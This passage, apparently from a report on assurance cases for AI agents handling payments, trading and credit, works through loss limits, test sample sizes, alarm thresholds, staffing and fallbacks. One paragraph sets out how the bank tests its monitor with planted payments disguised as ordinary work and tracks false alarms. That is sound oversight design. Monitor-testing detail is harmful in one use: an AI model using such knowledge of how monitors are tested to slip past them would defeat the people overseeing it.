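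The limit on losses from fraud through changed accounts is €100,000 a year, or ten losses of €10,000. With 73 attempts a year, the phone call to the supplier has to stop at least 63, or 86 per cent. The bank tests this by planting 200 false requests. The team passes if no more than 19 get through, which supports a miss rate below 14 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A team that catches 90 per cent of false requests would fail this test slightly more than half the time. The bank therefore needs either a larger test or a phone check that catches clearly more than the required 86 per cent.

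Payments to the wrong supplier may cost about €145,000, assuming that one payment in 100,000 is misdirected, the average payment is €1,000, and the bank recovers 80 per cent of the money. In the trial before launch, the agent processes ten days of real invoices while the old system makes the payments. If comparing their results reveals eight wrong recipients in 2 million payments, the upper bound on the agent's error rate is about seven in a million, below the assumed ten in a million. However, the comparison cannot reveal a payment that both systems would get wrong.

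An alarm sounds if the gap between what suppliers invoiced and what the bank paid them reaches €1,000 in a day, but a fault just below that level could cost nearly €365,000 a year. The bank therefore adds a second alarm at €5,000 a month to keep the cost of small errors within €60,000 a year.

The three allowances come to €305,000, leaving €95,000 for failures that nobody has thought of. That margin is a guess, and the bank could lose about three times as much in one day if criminals got past every other safeguard and took the full €300,000 allowed daily to recently changed accounts. The bank cannot cut this limit much, because about €200,000 a day goes to such accounts legitimately. It should tell whoever signs the case how much it could lose on the worst day, as well as how much it expects to lose in a year.

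After launch, the daily audit will quickly reveal a common fault. But even if a year of random checks found no payment to a wrong recipient, that would only support a rate below about one in 49,000. To check for the rate of one in 100,000, the bank has to rely on suppliers to report money that does not arrive, since they can do so for any payment, not just those audited.

The bank tests the monitor by sending planted payments through the live system to accounts the bank controls, making them look as much like ordinary work as possible. A test passes only if the money never leaves, so it fails if the monitor misses the payment or if a clerk releases it after the monitor correctly blocks it. The bank also records false alarms, about 800 a day at the rate Anthropic reported, because a monitor that blocked everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

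EU law already requires a bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. It is less clear whether a payment counts as unauthorised if the customer told the bank's agent to pay all genuine invoices and the agent paid a forged one by mistake. A promise in the contract to refund such payments avoids that argument. It also gives the bank a reason to keep its own claim accurate, because if customers bore the losses, the bank could save money by setting its limits too high and making its alarms less sensitive than they should be.

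If each approval, phone call, audited payment and alarm takes five minutes, the work comes to about 287 hours a day, or 36 clerks. Approving every payment would take 208 clerks, while selective review alone would take 21. The other 15 of the 36 are needed to gather evidence about the payments that nobody approves.

Even if those 36 clerks dropped all their other work, they could give a thirty-second check to only about 34,500 payments a day, roughly a sixth of the total, so the bank can't restore approval for every payment. If the fault affects only changed accounts, clerks can approve those payments from the next morning. If it affects everything, the bank has to send regular invoices through its old software and let the rest wait. The bank should state in the case which customers' payments to delay first, because staff will not decide that well during a failure on payday.

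### Payments, trading and credit

An assurance case that suits payments may not suit other parts of finance. Four differences matter most.

| | Payments | Trading | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the firm reverse an error? | Sometimes; an instant transfer usually only if the recipient agrees | Rarely, but it can sell what it bought by mistake, often at a loss | It can reconsider a refusal, but a bad loan is hard to recover |
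| How fast must it decide? | Seconds to days | Often milliseconds | Seconds to weeks |
| How soon do errors show? | Days or weeks, when a supplier complains | Seconds, if the firm adds up its positions | Months or years for bad loans; perhaps never for wrong refusals |
| Who bears the loss? | The customer, unless the bank refunds it | Mostly the firm, but others too in a crash | The lender for bad loans, the applicant for wrong refusals |

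The case for removing individual approval is strongest in trading. People are too slow to review each trade usefully, the firm loses its own money when a trade goes wrong, and software can detect an unwanted position almost immediately. The remaining danger is to the rest of the market, which a firm's own assurance case is poorly suited to address.

Payments are less urgent. A supplier who expects money on Friday loses little if a payment to a changed account waits until somebody has phoned to confirm the change, so there is rarely a good reason to skip that check. Requiring approval for a €60 invoice from a supplier the bank has paid every month for years adds cost but very little safety. The bank can tell these cases apart before it pays, so it can treat them differently.

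Consumer credit is the hardest of the three to assure once an agent replaces a fixed scoring model, even though lenders have automated it for so long. If the supplier updates the agent every 60 days, it will have replaced the model about six times before the lender has seen a year of repayments on the first version's loans. Early warnings can shorten the wait. 葉 mentions a regional bank whose machine-learning system identified over 95 per cent of bad loans to small and medium-sized firms at least three months in advance, though judging how useful that was would require knowing how many sound loans it also flagged.

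Wrong refusals are harder still to detect, since a lender never learns whether somebody it turned away would have repaid. One way to find out is to lend small sums to a random sample of people the agent narrowly refused. If the lender lends €1,000 each to 500 of them and 8 per cent repay nothing, it loses €40,000 and gains its only direct evidence of how many reliable borrowers the agent is turning away. That evidence comes too late for people refused in the meantime, who would benefit more from having their application reviewed by a person with the power to change the decision.
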